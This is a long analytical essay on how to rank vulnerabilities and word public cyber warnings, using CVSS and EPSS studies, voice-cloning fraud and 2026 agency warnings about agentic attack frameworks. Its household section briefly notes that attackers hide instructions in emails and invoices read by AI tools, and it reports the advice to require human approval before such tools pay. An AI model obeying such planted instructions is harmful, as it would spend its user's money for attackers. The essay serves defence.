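A ranking can be judged by its coverage and efficiency. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a team chose to fix first. Efficiency is the share of the flaws it chose that attackers exploited. A team can reach 100% coverage by fixing everything, but with low efficiency, while a team that fixes only the few flaws it is sure attackers will exploit can have high efficiency but low coverage.

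In this invented example, a team's systems have 1,000 flaws, and attackers will exploit 20 of them. The team can fix every flaw with a CVSS score of at least 7, or only those with the highest EPSS scores.

| Rule | Flaws chosen | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 500 | 16 | 16/20 = 80% | 16/500 = 3.2% |
| Highest EPSS scores | 50 | 12 | 12/20 = 60% | 12/50 = 24% |

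The long list misses four exploited flaws, and 96.8% of its entries are false alarms. The short list misses eight, and 76% of its entries are false alarms. If the long list includes everything on the short one, its other 450 flaws contain four that attackers will exploit, or about one in 112. Fixing those 450 is worthwhile if an exploited flaw costs the team more than about 112 times as much as a fix. A hospital might well fix all 500 flaws, while a small firm might fix only the 50 on the short list.

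Real CVSS thresholds are similarly inefficient. *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (Roytman and Jacobs, 2019) reports 5% to 7% efficiency and 45% to 65% coverage for a threshold of 7. Empirical Security, which builds the EPSS model, says in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that such a threshold flags more than half of all published CVEs.

Combining the systems looks better still. In *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025) kept flaws that were in KEV or had an EPSS score of at least 0.088, then dropped any with a CVSS score below 7. Across 28,377 flaws, this rule covered 85.6% of those that security companies had reported as exploited. It was 18 times as efficient as CVSS alone and cut urgent work by about 95%. However, the study used EPSS scores and the KEV list from a single date, so some scores may already have reflected the attacks they seemed to predict. A fairer test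 would use only information available when a team had to choose which flaws to fix.

### A fixed budget and thousands of ties

Martinuz and Ceravolo ran such a test on flaws published between 17 March and 31 December 2025 and, separately, on those from the first three months of 2026. They found each flaw's CVSS and EPSS scores 30 days after publication and removed any flaws that CISA had already put in KEV. They assumed that a team could examine 5% of the rest and compared two lists of that length, one of the flaws with the highest CVSS scores and one of those with the highest EPSS scores. Then they counted how many flaws on each list entered KEV during the following 180 days.

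| | March to December 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws compared | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Places on each list | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws that later entered KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Found by the CVSS list | 5 | 4 |
| Found by the EPSS list | 16 | 3 |
| Found by neither | 21 | 6 |

In 2025 the EPSS list included 16 of the 40 flaws that entered KEV (40%), and the CVSS list included five (12.5%). A random 5% of all flaws would have included about two, so both lists were useful. Both were also very inefficient, since only 0.83% of the flaws on the EPSS list and 0.26% of those on the CVSS list entered KEV, because so few flaws ever do. More than half of the 40 were on neither list.

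The CVSS list depended mostly on the tie-breaking rule. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws shared a score of 9.8, but only 1,678 places were available for them. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled those places with the flaws that the NVD had published earliest, a rule they had fixed in advance. With other choices among the tied flaws, the CVSS list could have found three to nine of the 40, still fewer than the 16 on the EPSS list. In early 2026, it could have found one to five of the 11. The EPSS list found three, which is within that range, so the apparent lead for CVSS came from how the ties were broken.

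One of the flaws the rule left out in 2026 scored 9.8, the same as those it selected. It missed the list because it was published on 11 March, and the last places went to flaws published on 11 February. A team could avoid such arbitrary choices by examining every flaw tied at the cutoff, but that would have increased its 2025 list from 1,919 flaws to 3,984.

Score inflation produces ties at the top of the scale. About one in eight of the 2025 flaws with a usable CVSS score were rated 9.8 or higher. The scale has only 101 possible values, and a flaw with the worst rating on every question about access and damage gets exactly 9.8 unless it also gives attackers a way into other systems. The move from CVSS version 2 to version 3 also raised scores, though the flaws were no more dangerous. Hellsten and colleagues found that 113 flaws scored under both versions averaged 6.37 in version 2 and 7.55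 in version 3.

The test has limits. The groups contain only 40 and 11 flaws that later entered KEV, so a few more listings could change the results, especially for 2026. KEV also records the date CISA listed a flaw, which may be well after the first attack. The scores came from version 4 of EPSS, which version 5 replaced on 15 June 2026. Version 5 ranks flaws better on its makers' own measure, scoring 0.633 against version 4's 0.514. Random guessing would score about 0.025.

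### Do low EPSS scores on exploited flaws show that it fails?

Koscinski and colleagues were much more critical of EPSS. They checked the EPSS scores of all 1,226 flaws then in KEV at the start of each month before CISA listed them. Only 19.9% had reached 0.5 before listing, and 8.3% had reached 0.9. Another 22.4% had no score before listing. They concluded that EPSS rarely predicted exploitation and was unreliable when used alone.

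An EPSS score estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, so low scores among exploited flaws do not show that the model is wrong. If it gives 1,000 flaws a score of 0.05 each and attackers exploit 50 of them in that time, its forecast was exactly right, even though all 50 had low scores. Counting low scores among exploited flaws cannot separate a good forecast from a bad one, because it leaves out the 950 flaws that attackers did not exploit. The proper test for any forecast of an attack is calibration, the agreement between stated and actual frequency.

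No forecast can cover flaws that attackers exploit before a CVE exists to score. CISA adds others to KEV almost immediately. In the 2025 group that Martinuz and Ceravolo studied, it had listed 70 flaws by the end of the first week after publication and listed only 62 more over the next 29 weeks or so. Monthly readings of EPSS exaggerate the problem. A flaw published on the 5th and listed on the 20th would count as having no score, even if EPSS had rated it every day in between.

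CISA (2026) said in a notice of its June order that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Among the flaws published in early 2026, CISA listed 27 in the first week and 17 over the same later period. That is a slightly higher early share than in 2025, but the numbers are too small to show a trend. EPSS learns from past attacks, so if attackers speed up or change targets, its scores may be too low until it has learned the new pattern.

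Cyentia's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?* gives another defence of EPSS, which is that KEV records whether attackers have ever used a flaw, while EPSS forecasts whether they will use it next. Just under 100 flaws in KEV had been attacked in the past, but the EPSS data partners saw no attacks on them in September 2023. This is a good reason for a low score today, but it does not answer Koscinski and colleagues' criticism, because they looked only at scores from before the listing. Cyentia also notes that the low-scoring flaws in KEV more often need local access or an account, or have no published attack code. EPSS may be weak on these flaws, because attacks on them are rarer and harder for sensors to see.

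Koscinski and colleagues also observed that CVSS gave high scores to exploited flaws more consistently. Their sample included 600 Microsoft flaws from April to July 2024, of which 13 were in KEV, and CVSS rated 12 of the 13 above 7. But it also rated more than half of all 600 above 7, so it would be expected to rate most of the exploited ones that high too.

Their practical advice still holds. A team that waits for a score of 0.5 will miss most of the flaws that end up in KEV. EPSS works much better for ranking flaws, or with a threshold nearer the 0.088 that Shimizu and Hashimoto used. EPSS also looks only 30 days ahead, and some decisions last longer. *Assessing Vulnerability Risks*, guidance from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes a security officer deciding whether to accept a flaw that would be hard to fix. It has a CVSS score of 7.4, and EPSS gives it a 1% chance of exploitation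 in the next 30 days. If that rate held, the chance over a year would be about 11%, which is a better figure for a decision that will stand that long. Hellsten and colleagues converted the scores of their 113 flaws to yearly figures in the same way, and the median rose from 0.03 to 0.35. These yearly figures are only rough because attack rates change.

### Rules for grading a public warning

A warning should give severity and likelihood separately. Koscinski and colleagues advise against averaging the systems' scores. An average can give very different flaws the same score. Averaging CVSS with EPSS, multiplied by 10 to match the CVSS scale, gives 5.0 both to a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 and a 2% chance of exploitation and to a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 and a 50% chance. The owner of a dam should worry more about the first flaw, and a company with many ordinary office computers probably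 about the second.

Hellsten and colleagues are more open to combined scores. They applied the systems to 592 flaws in a model of the Ukrainian power network that attackers shut down in 2015, and found much disagreement. They point out that this doesn't make any of the systems wrong, since each measures a different part of the risk, and they suggest formulas for combining them. Such formulas may help an organisation that has chosen its own weights. But people who receive a public warning would weight the parts differently from one another, so its sender should leave the weighting to them.

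Stating the likelihood separately can backfire when the number is low, as it did in LeClerc's salting experiments. The sender can reduce the problem by stating the period the number covers, such as a year for a decision that will last a year, and the likelihood below which the precaution is no longer worth taking.

Agencies should use the top grade sparingly. Readers can't tell where to start when thousands of flaws score 9.8, and they will have the same problem if an agency calls every AI-related threat critical. SSVC can be much stricter. In the power network model, 621 of 659 records got Track and only two got Act, the highest grade. But a scale can also be too strict to help readers rank the flaws in the middle, and at least three-quarters of the flaws in that model had the same SSVC label.

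Scarcity is best achieved by setting demanding conditions for the top grade in advance, such as attacks under way against the people receiving the warning. A fixed quota would be simpler, but in a bad month it would force the sender to understate a real emergency. If too many threats meet the conditions at once, the sender can narrow the audience for each warning and keep the meaning of the grade unchanged. (The same care applies to alert levels for a whole population.)

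A rating should come with the facts that would change it. The n8n flaw's EPSS score rose eighteenfold in about three weeks, and one study that Hellsten and colleagues cite found that EPSS scores changed for an average of 677 flaws a day. Because of such changes, CISA tells analysts to date their answer about exploitation. Its SSVC guide does not allow "unknown" as an answer, so analysts must make the most reasonable assumption. A public warning should identify which of its claims are assumptions like these, because those are the most likely to change.

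CISA's June order states such facts in advance. The deadline for a fix depends on the four factors, so an agency knows that a new KEV listing can shorten it. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* adds that agencies can change a deadline themselves, for example by taking a system off the internet, which gives readers an option when they can't install the patch.

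Finally, each grade needs a recommended action. "Critical" does not tell a shop owner whether to close the shop's website tonight. SSVC's labels do better because each one indicates who should get involved and how soon. The June order goes further. It sets deadlines of three to 60 days, requires a check for intruders for the most urgent flaws, and lets some low-risk ones wait until the next major upgrade. Warnings should also tell people what they can safely postpone, so that they have more time for serious flaws. If a sender would recommend the same action for two neighbouring grades, the scale probably needs only one of them.

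### Voice-cloning fraud for two audiences

These rules can also apply to threats without a CVE. In voice-cloning fraud, a criminal uses AI to imitate someone the victim trusts, usually to ask for money. Households might hear a relative's cloned voice claiming to have been arrested and to need bail, while staff who make company payments might hear their finance director's cloned voice ordering an urgent transfer.

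No equivalent of EPSS exists for AI voice fraud. Counts of the fraud are unreliable because victims often cannot tell whether AI produced the voice, and many don't report it. The warning should therefore describe its likelihood rating as a rough judgement. Severity is easier to judge. A household might lose anything from a few hundred pounds to its savings, while a company can lose far more in one transfer. In early 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with faked images and voices of colleagues.

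Executives are also more likely to be attacked than any one household. A criminal has good reason to spend days preparing an attack on someone who can transfer millions, and executives' voices are easy to find in interviews and recorded presentations. There are many more households, and each would yield much less money, so the chance that any one of them is attacked in a given year is probably low.

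The grades below rise from "be aware" to "prepare", "act soon" and "act now". The ratings are illustrative judgements and would need local evidence before anyone published them.

| | Households | Staff who make company payments |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Moderate for most, severe for people who could lose their savings | High |
| Likelihood over the next year | Low for any one household | Higher, especially where executives' voices are public |
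| Grade | Be aware | Act soon |
| Action | If a call asks for money urgently, hang up and ring the person on a number you already have | This month, require a call back to a known number and a second person's approval for large or unusual payments |
| What would raise it | Reports of such calls in the area, or of criminals making them in bulk without human callers | Reports of attacks on similar companies, or of fraud that got past a call back |
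| What would lower it | A year of good reporting that shows very few cases | Banks reliably checking who is really receiving large payments |

The household advice is useful even if fraud is unlikely, because nobody has to do anything until a suspicious call comes. Suppose that ringing back takes five minutes, worth about £1, and that the caller wants £2,000. If ringing back always exposes fraud, it is worthwhile even if only one such call in 2,000 is fraudulent. For a company payment of £500,000, a check that takes ten minutes of staff time, worth £5, is justified if one request in 100,000 is fraudulent. Calling back therefore doesn't imply that an employee suspects the finance director, and the company should say so when it sets the rule.

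Neither audience gets "act now", because a few well-known cases don't show that criminals are calling either group today. If several companies in one industry reported such calls within a week, payment staff at similar companies should get "act now", with details of the calls and an instruction to hold unusual transfers until someone has checked them. Households could stay at "be aware".

The likelihood rating for households depends most on automation, one of the factors in CISA's order. A human caller can hold only one conversation at a time, which limits how many families a criminal can try. If AI systems held the whole conversation, that limit would largely disappear, and small sums would become worth stealing. Households would then need a higher likelihood rating, but the severity of each fraud and the advice to ring back would stay the same.

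## Choosing between a specific warning and a general one

A grade tells people how serious and how likely a threat is, but the sender still has to decide how much detail to give. A specific warning names the threat, the people exposed and the action required, while a general one tells people only that danger is high. Most of the AI cyber warnings of 2026 fall between the two, and research on other kinds of warning suggests how the choice affects readers.

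### What wording does

Google's Chrome browser warns users when it can't verify a website's certificate. Herley thought this kind of warning almost never saved anyone from harm. *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at Google, describes a redesign meant to help people understand the danger and get them to turn back. People understood the new warning less well than the team had hoped, but many more of them turned back. Felt and colleagues attributed the increase to the layout, which made the safe choice a prominent button and put the option to continue behind a less visible link.

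People can follow a warning they don't understand if the sender controls the screen and one choice is clearly safer. An agency that emails an administrator can't use the design of a screen to steer them toward the safer choice. The administrator has to find out which machines are affected, weigh the downtime and choose among several fixes, so a misunderstood message will probably lead to the wrong action or none.

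Senders who can't control a warning's layout often try to frighten people instead. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined many experiments on such messages in *Appealing to Fear* (2015). On average, the messages changed people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They worked better when they told people what they could do about the danger, so a severe warning without a usable instruction is likely to be less effective. They also worked better for actions people take once than for those they must keep repeating. This suggests asking people to switch on automatic updates before asking them to stay vigilant, which is consistent with Herley's arithmetic about daily chores.

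General warnings about deception can make people doubt genuine material. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports survey experiments on deepfakes, which are realistic videos made with AI. People who had read a general warning that such videos exist were more likely to disbelieve real videos, and they were no better at spotting fake ones.

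Suppose someone watches 100 videos, five of which are fake. Before seeing a general warning, they doubt two of the fakes and 10 of the real videos. Afterwards, they doubt three of the fakes and 30 of the real videos. They now catch one more fake but reject 20 more real videos, so the warning helped only if believing a fake does more than 20 times as much harm as disbelieving a real video. The warning made them more suspicious of everything because it gave them no way to tell fake videos from real ones.

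The advice to hang up and ring a relative on a known number avoids this problem because people don't have to judge whether a voice sounds real. A warning about AI fakes should therefore recommend a check that gives different results for real and fake messages. If the issuer of the warning knows of no such check, a general warning may do more harm than good.

An even more specific warning tells one person that a criminal is deceiving them now. *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report* describes an FBI initiative that has notified more than 8,000 fraud victims and, by the bureau's estimate, reduced their losses by more than $500 million, or about $62,500 per person notified. The estimate comes from the agency that runs the initiative, not from a trial, so it doesn't establish how many victims would have stopped paying anyway. Even if the true saving were a tenth as large, it would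 far exceed the likely cost of a phone call.

The FBI also has a general slogan, "Take a Beat", which urges people to resist pressure and look for signs of a scam before acting. The same report recorded 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. Direct notification depends on investigators finding the victim in time, but the slogan also reaches people they haven't identified, and pausing takes little effort.

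### Six warnings from 2026

The 2026 warnings from agencies and companies about AI-enabled attacks on organisations varied widely in detail. The Five Eyes statement of 22 June was the broadest. According to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026), officials from the five countries said that AI was about to greatly strengthen hackers and the threat needed urgent action. Muncaster (2026), in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, described the statement as a rare call to action.

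The best-known line from the statement was that the timeline was months, not years. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes a similar line with a different meaning, that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". The first is a forecast that readers can only believe or doubt. The second is less memorable but more useful, because a company's board can act on it by reviewing its risk assessment every few months.

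On 27 August more than 100 companies and other organisations, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They warned that defenders had only a short time to prepare, a claim CBS News used in its headline, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). According to 吕 (2026), in *百余家科技巨头联名警告*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the signatories asked all organisations to make cyber defence a priority for their top leaders and patch their riskiest flaws. They also asked security companies to test their products against the newest AI, governments to pay for the defence of essential services, and AI companies to let defenders use their strongest models during major incidents.

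Dividing the requests by audience was a good idea. But the letter had no timetable or spending commitments, so nobody can check whether the signatories did their part. Many of them also sell AI models or security products, so a reader could reasonably wonder whether the letter was a warning or marketing. Committing to spend a specific sum by a specific date would have helped to answer that doubt.

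The FBI was much more specific in *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), published on 13 November. ARTEX is one of the agentic offensive frameworks that the NCSC described later that month. The FBI listed ten sectors that attackers had targeted with it since August, and said that in some intrusions they had gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. It also described particular campaigns, such as attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

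The NCSC's post of 24 November was about attackers' use of such frameworks in general. Martin reports that the agency named ARTEX and five others but told readers that "different tools come and go". The agency also gave organisations questions to answer about themselves. Such questions help when the sender can't know who is exposed, because readers can work out from their answers whether they are.

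Six days later CISA issued *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), reporting that it had responded to "numerous incidents" across government and critical infrastructure. Finally, on 5 December, the FBI published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which listed signs of an attack and internet addresses that attackers had used. In *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, Constantin (2026) counted 102 addresses.

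| Warning | Who is exposed | Evidence | Action | Grade | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes, 22 June | Governments and businesses in general | Expected abilities of new models | Act urgently and prepare to adapt | None, only a timescale of "months" | None |
| Open letter, 27 August | Everyone, especially hospitals, water, power and internet infrastructure | Improving models and long-neglected weaknesses | Different requests for four groups | None, only a "limited window" | None |
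| FBI, 13 November | Ten sectors, especially organisations with systems open to the internet | Named campaigns with figures | Steps against ARTEX | None | None |
| NCSC, 24 November | Organisations in multiple sectors | Incidents since September, without a count | Answer the questions and follow established good practice | None | None |
| CISA, 30 November | Government at all levels and critical infrastructure | "Numerous" incidents, without a count | Ten measures, mostly standard practice | None, only "immediately" | None |
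| FBI, 5 December | Organisations worldwide, including government and law enforcement | Campaigns since October and 102 addresses, without named victims | A long list, from automatic containment to automated testing | None | None |

None of the six warnings has a grade or an end date. Every sender used urgent language, so a reader who received all six could not tell which deserved attention first. The reader also could not tell whether the June statement still applied in December. CISA did date its evidence "As of November 2026", so readers can tell how old it is.

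The closest thing to an end date came with a related FBI campaign to help organisations defend themselves, which will last 90 days according to *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026). It will end around the beginning of March 2027, when the FBI could report whether the danger has changed. The danger could outlast the campaign, so the FBI would still need to tell people whether to relax.

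CISA's evidence is too vague to use in the cost-loss rule. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*), and CISA did not separate attempts from successful break-ins (The Hacker News, 2026, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government*).

The same article contains a better example from the security company CrowdStrike, which linked ARTEX to an October campaign by a group based in China. The group targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine, a success rate of at most 4.5%. If every such infection led to the full loss, the company in the earlier example, with its 1% threshold, would need at least a 22% chance of being targeted for an urgent patch to pay for itself. Readers can use these figures for a rough calculation, but one campaign against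 targets such as foreign ministries can't give a reliable rate for ordinary firms.

Specific claims can be wrong, as the ARTEX alert shows. In one version, the FBI said that an attack on customers of a backup service had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts. The version republished on 19 November in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) refers instead to "attempted sign-ins", a much weaker claim that matches Microsoft's account as The Hacker News reports it. Readers could spot the exaggeration only because the FBI had given a number and named the service. An equally exaggerated general warning would have been much harder to correct. When an agency corrects such a claim, it should mark the change, since people who read the first version are unlikely to compare the two.

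To reduce confusion, the FBI should also have said in its alert that it had no evidence linking the tool to that autumn's outages. It published the alert during the outages, on the day a nationwide ground stop halted flights for hours, so anyone who checked the news before acting could easily have assumed a connection. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, had to explain that officials had not linked any of the outages to the tool.

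### Why the FBI widened its warning

In November the FBI warned about one tool, and three weeks later it warned about a class of tools. In the second notice, it described ARTEX as "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks. The stated purpose of that notice was to update the signs of attack, but there are several plausible reasons for its wider scope.

Withdrawing ARTEX did not stop its spread. Its developer released it in July and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies, local variants and a paid version remained. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and security testers, so the count does not measure the number of attackers. Still, a warning tied to the original download would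 have covered only a small part of the problem.

Attackers could also switch to other tools. CISA named five frameworks and the NCSC named six. Only ARTEX, Cairn and PentAGI appear on both lists, so the two agencies named eight tools within a week. An administrator who blocked or searched for only one of them could have missed an attacker using another.

Most importantly, the recommended action is nearly the same for all the frameworks. CISA said that the frameworks do not change attackers' techniques or the flaws attackers target. To stop an attack through a forgotten system, its owner has to protect that system, whichever tool finds it. When a detail doesn't change the recommended action, the sender can leave it out of the main message.

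Detection does depend on the tool, so the FBI kept its specific advice for that task. It listed signs that separate ARTEX from similar software, such as the tool's name in file names, and cautioned that attackers may disguise some of them. The notice therefore gives advice about this class of tools to anyone fixing weaknesses and advice about ARTEX to anyone searching logs. A sender who widens a warning should likewise keep any detail that some readers still need.

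Widening the warning also had drawbacks. The December notice contains nothing comparable to the South Korean case or the three-hour intrusions, the facts most likely to convince a sceptical manager. A warning about a class of tools is also hard to end. The FBI could withdraw a warning about one tool when attackers abandoned it, but attackers are unlikely to give up automation. Readers may gradually start to ignore the wider notice if it has no end date. A fixed review date would at least require someone to decide whether to renew it.

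### "Super intelligence" for AI

The December notice uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" throughout. Skinner explains that the FBI did this because a Trump administration executive order directs agencies to do so. The November alert and CISA's notice also used the term.

In most writing about AI, superintelligence means a system far more capable than the best human experts. A reader who knows this meaning could conclude from the FBI's title that criminals have such a system. The notice describes the much more ordinary agentic frameworks that CISA and the NCSC had warned about. The Hacker News adds that in the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

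The word "superintelligence" could frighten people outside the field while making them think that nothing they do will help. Tannenbaum and colleagues' findings suggest that fear persuades people less when they don't know what to do. A small firm, for example, may see little point in changing a password to stop a superintelligence. Specialists are more likely to know what the agency means, but some may think the term is an exaggeration and trust the rest of the notice less.

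Inconsistent terminology makes advice harder to find and compare. The NCSC wrote about AI, CISA about "super intelligence (SI) agents" and the FBI about "SI-enabled" attacks, though all three were referring to the same frameworks. A non-specialist who received all three warnings could think they were about different threats.

News reports solved part of the problem. Skinner and Constantin both explained the term, and The Hacker News put "Autonomous AI" in its headline. People who learned of the notice from these reports got a clearer message than those who read the original.

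An agency could cheaply test how much the word affects readers. It could show one group the notice as published and another the same notice with "artificial intelligence" in place of "super intelligence", then ask both groups what the attackers can do, whether the recommended steps would help and what they themselves would do first. An agency bound by the order could also define the term at its first use, as "super intelligence (SI), the government's term for artificial intelligence".

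### What households could do with the December notice

In the notice, the FBI recommended steps for organisations, such as replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones, isolating compromised systems automatically and restricting access to management consoles. Skinner notes that the notice was mainly for businesses and agencies. But the FBI released it as a public service announcement and put the advice under the heading "Tips to Protect Yourself", so a member of the public could reasonably expect to find something to do.

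The 102 addresses would not help most households either. The FBI advised organisations to investigate an address before blocking it, because cloud providers reassign addresses and one that an attacker used in October may now belong to someone harmless. A company with a security team can check its records for past contact with the addresses. A householder who blocked all 102 would gain very little protection and might lose access to a legitimate service.

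The November alert is marked "TLP:CLEAR", a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which sets out how widely people may share information. The label means that anyone may pass the document on, but a householder who doesn't know the protocol could mistake it for an all-clear.

Two of the FBI's points do apply at home. The first is to expose less to the internet, which for a household might mean turning off unused remote access to a router or camera. The second concerns AI tools that read emails, invoices and other outside material. Attackers can hide instructions there, so the FBI recommended that companies require human approval before these tools make payments. Someone whose AI assistant reads their email and can spend their money should set the same limit.

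Journalists supplied advice that the FBI had not included. Skinner quotes Erica Portnoy of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who recommended updating software, using unique passwords and turning on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The advice is sound but was just as sound a year earlier, so it gives households no reason to act differently after this warning.

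Households are mostly exposed to these attacks at second hand, when an organisation loses their data, as the 67,000 people in South Korea found. A notice for them could be very short:

> Criminals are using AI to break into organisations that may hold your details. Your own devices need only their normal updates today. If a company tells you it has lost your data, change your password there and anywhere else you used it. Callers may know your details, so ring back on a number you already have before you pay anyone.

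This version tells readers what has changed, what they can ignore and which event should make them act. The FBI has given households usable advice before. Its December 2025 notice told people never to give anyone a two-factor code by email or message, and to agree on a secret word with their family to verify one another's identity (FBI, 2025). Agreeing on a word takes one conversation and gives people a check against a cloned voice.

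### People the warning does not name

Unlike a general warning, a specific one may lead people it doesn't name to conclude that they are safe. The November alert named ten sectors, including finance, healthcare and energy, but not education, retail or transport. The FBI introduced the list with "including", so it did not mean that other sectors were safe. A busy school administrator could still see that schools were not listed and disregard the alert. The warning would then have failed at "judged relevant", one of the six steps from warning to action, because of the sender's own wording.

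How often this happens with cyber warnings is uncertain, but an invented example shows when it would matter. Suppose attackers are targeting a type of system that 1,000 of 10,000 organisations run. If the agency warns everyone in general terms, 20% respond. It can instead name the sectors it knows about, which contain 2,000 organisations, including 600 of the exposed ones. Half of the organisations in those sectors then respond, but only 5% of the others do, because they feel safe. If the agency instead describes the system and says that anyone running it is exposed, 70% of those running it can tell that they do, half of these respond, and almost nobody else does.

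| What the agency names | Exposed organisations that respond | Others that respond needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (general warning) | 200 of 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Sectors | 320 of 1,000 | 1,080 |
| The affected system | 350 of 1,000 | Almost none |

Naming sectors helped here because the list contained most of the exposed organisations. It raised the response by 30 percentage points among exposed organisations in the named sectors and lowered it by 15 points among the rest. If f is the share of exposed organisations in the named sectors, naming them raises the overall response when f × 30 is greater than (1 − f) × 15, which means f must be greater than one third. An agency that has seen only a few incidents may not know whether its list covers that share, because the first victims to report are often those with the best security teams or the strictest reporting rules.

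Naming the affected system avoids most of this difficulty, as long as people know which systems they use. The FBI did some of this too, by addressing organisations that have applications open to the internet, self-service portals, cloud infrastructure or connections to suppliers. A school with an online portal for parents could tell that the warning applied to it, even though schools were not on the list of sectors. A warning should describe the affected systems first, then list sectors only as examples of where attacks have already happened.

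The sender can add a default action for people who can't tell whether they are exposed, such as "If you do not know whether you run this product, ask your supplier by Friday." It also helps to say who is not affected, when the sender is confident of it. Telling people that a flaw does not affect home routers spares many households some worry and suppliers many phone calls. A sender who is not sure should say that the warning lists only the cases known so far.

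### When to be specific

A specific warning works best when people can tell they are exposed and when the required action differs from what they already do. CISA's alert was weak on the second point. It listed ten measures for organisations to take "immediately". One was separating networks into segments, which can take months. Others, such as limiting internet access, patching and collecting logs, are things most security teams already know they should do. Only a few instructions were particular to the threat, such as watching for sudden bursts of activity and for security tools that have stopped working. The alert might have worked better if it had put those first and moved the standard measures to a separate list for longer-term work.

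The FBI's December notice had more advice that would change a team's plans. For example, the FBI advised organisations to fix weaknesses on the routes to their most important systems before working down a general list of severity scores, and to automate some responses, since an attacker may need less than three hours. A team could decide to do either on the day it read the notice.

In Zurier (2026), *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos called for still more direct warnings. He said that if the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, the fourth should hear about it in time to respond. His advice to agencies was "Tell them what to look for, what to do first and who to call." He also described someone at a small water utility who gets such an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to disconnect without cutting off the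 water. A specific warning is of limited use to that person unless the utility has already decided what it can shut down and who is allowed to order it.

### When a general warning is justified

A general warning makes sense when nearly everyone is exposed. Anyone with a phone can receive a call from a cloned voice, so an agency gains little by listing the likely victims and risks leaving somebody out. But the warning should still recommend a specific action, such as agreeing on a family code word or calling the person back. Much of the trouble with general warnings comes from senders who are vague about the action as well as the audience.

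The second case is when details would help attackers. If a flaw has no patch, naming the product shows attackers where to look, and AI may help them find the flaw from very little information. An agency might then publish only a general request, such as removing unnecessary systems from the internet, and privately warn the product's known owners. The FBI does something similar when it calls fraud victims. However, agencies can't always find every owner, and information shared with thousands of companies is likely to leak.

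This reason is much weaker once attackers know the details. 吕 reports that US agencies warned in the summer that attackers were using AI-written scripts to study a make of industrial controller common in water and power plants. The attackers already knew which controller they were studying, so naming it mainly helped the plants. The sender should ask whether attackers would learn anything new from the warning. Publishing the 102 addresses, for example, showed attackers which of their servers investigators had noticed. The attackers could then replace those servers, which is one more reason to treat such a list as a record of past attacks.

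Finally, leaders may need a general warning before they will spend money. A board doesn't choose whether to block an address, but it decides whether to replace hundreds of old systems, and no single flaw justifies that cost. When the NCSC launched its annual review in November, it warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and called for urgent investment. A board can budget for "within two years", but the June statement's "months" left it unclear whether leaders should act this week or in the next financial year.

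Technical staff can also attach such warnings to funding requests they have made before. John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, told Zurier that warnings make some organisations uncomfortable because they may later have to answer for how they responded. Leaders who have ignored a colleague's memo may find it harder to ignore an official statement that investigators could cite after a breach. The same pressure could lead them to buy something quickly to show that they acted, and the open letter's signatories include many companies with something to sell.

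A general warning to leaders should end with a specific request. It could ask each board to obtain, before its next budget, a list of internet-facing systems that their makers no longer support, with the price of replacing or disconnecting each one. Organisations in any industry can make this list, and it gives the board a decision to make. A board that finds nothing on its list can spend the money elsewhere. Each general warning also uses up some of leaders' attention, so an agency without such a request should probably wait until it has one.

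## Getting organisations to act on patch advisories

Affected systems can stay unpatched for months even after an advisory names the product, the flaw and the fix. In 2017, attackers stole data from the credit-reporting company Equifax, and malicious software locked computers across the English health service. Both attacks exploited flaws that official alerts had described weeks earlier.

### Equifax

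The Equifax attackers used a flaw in Apache Struts, free software for building web applications. The flaw became public on 7 March 2017, and the US Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax the next day. On 9 March the company's security team emailed the alert to more than 400 people, telling anyone who ran Struts to install the patch within 48 hours, according to IT World Canada's *Congress report*. Company policy set the same deadline for all critical flaws.

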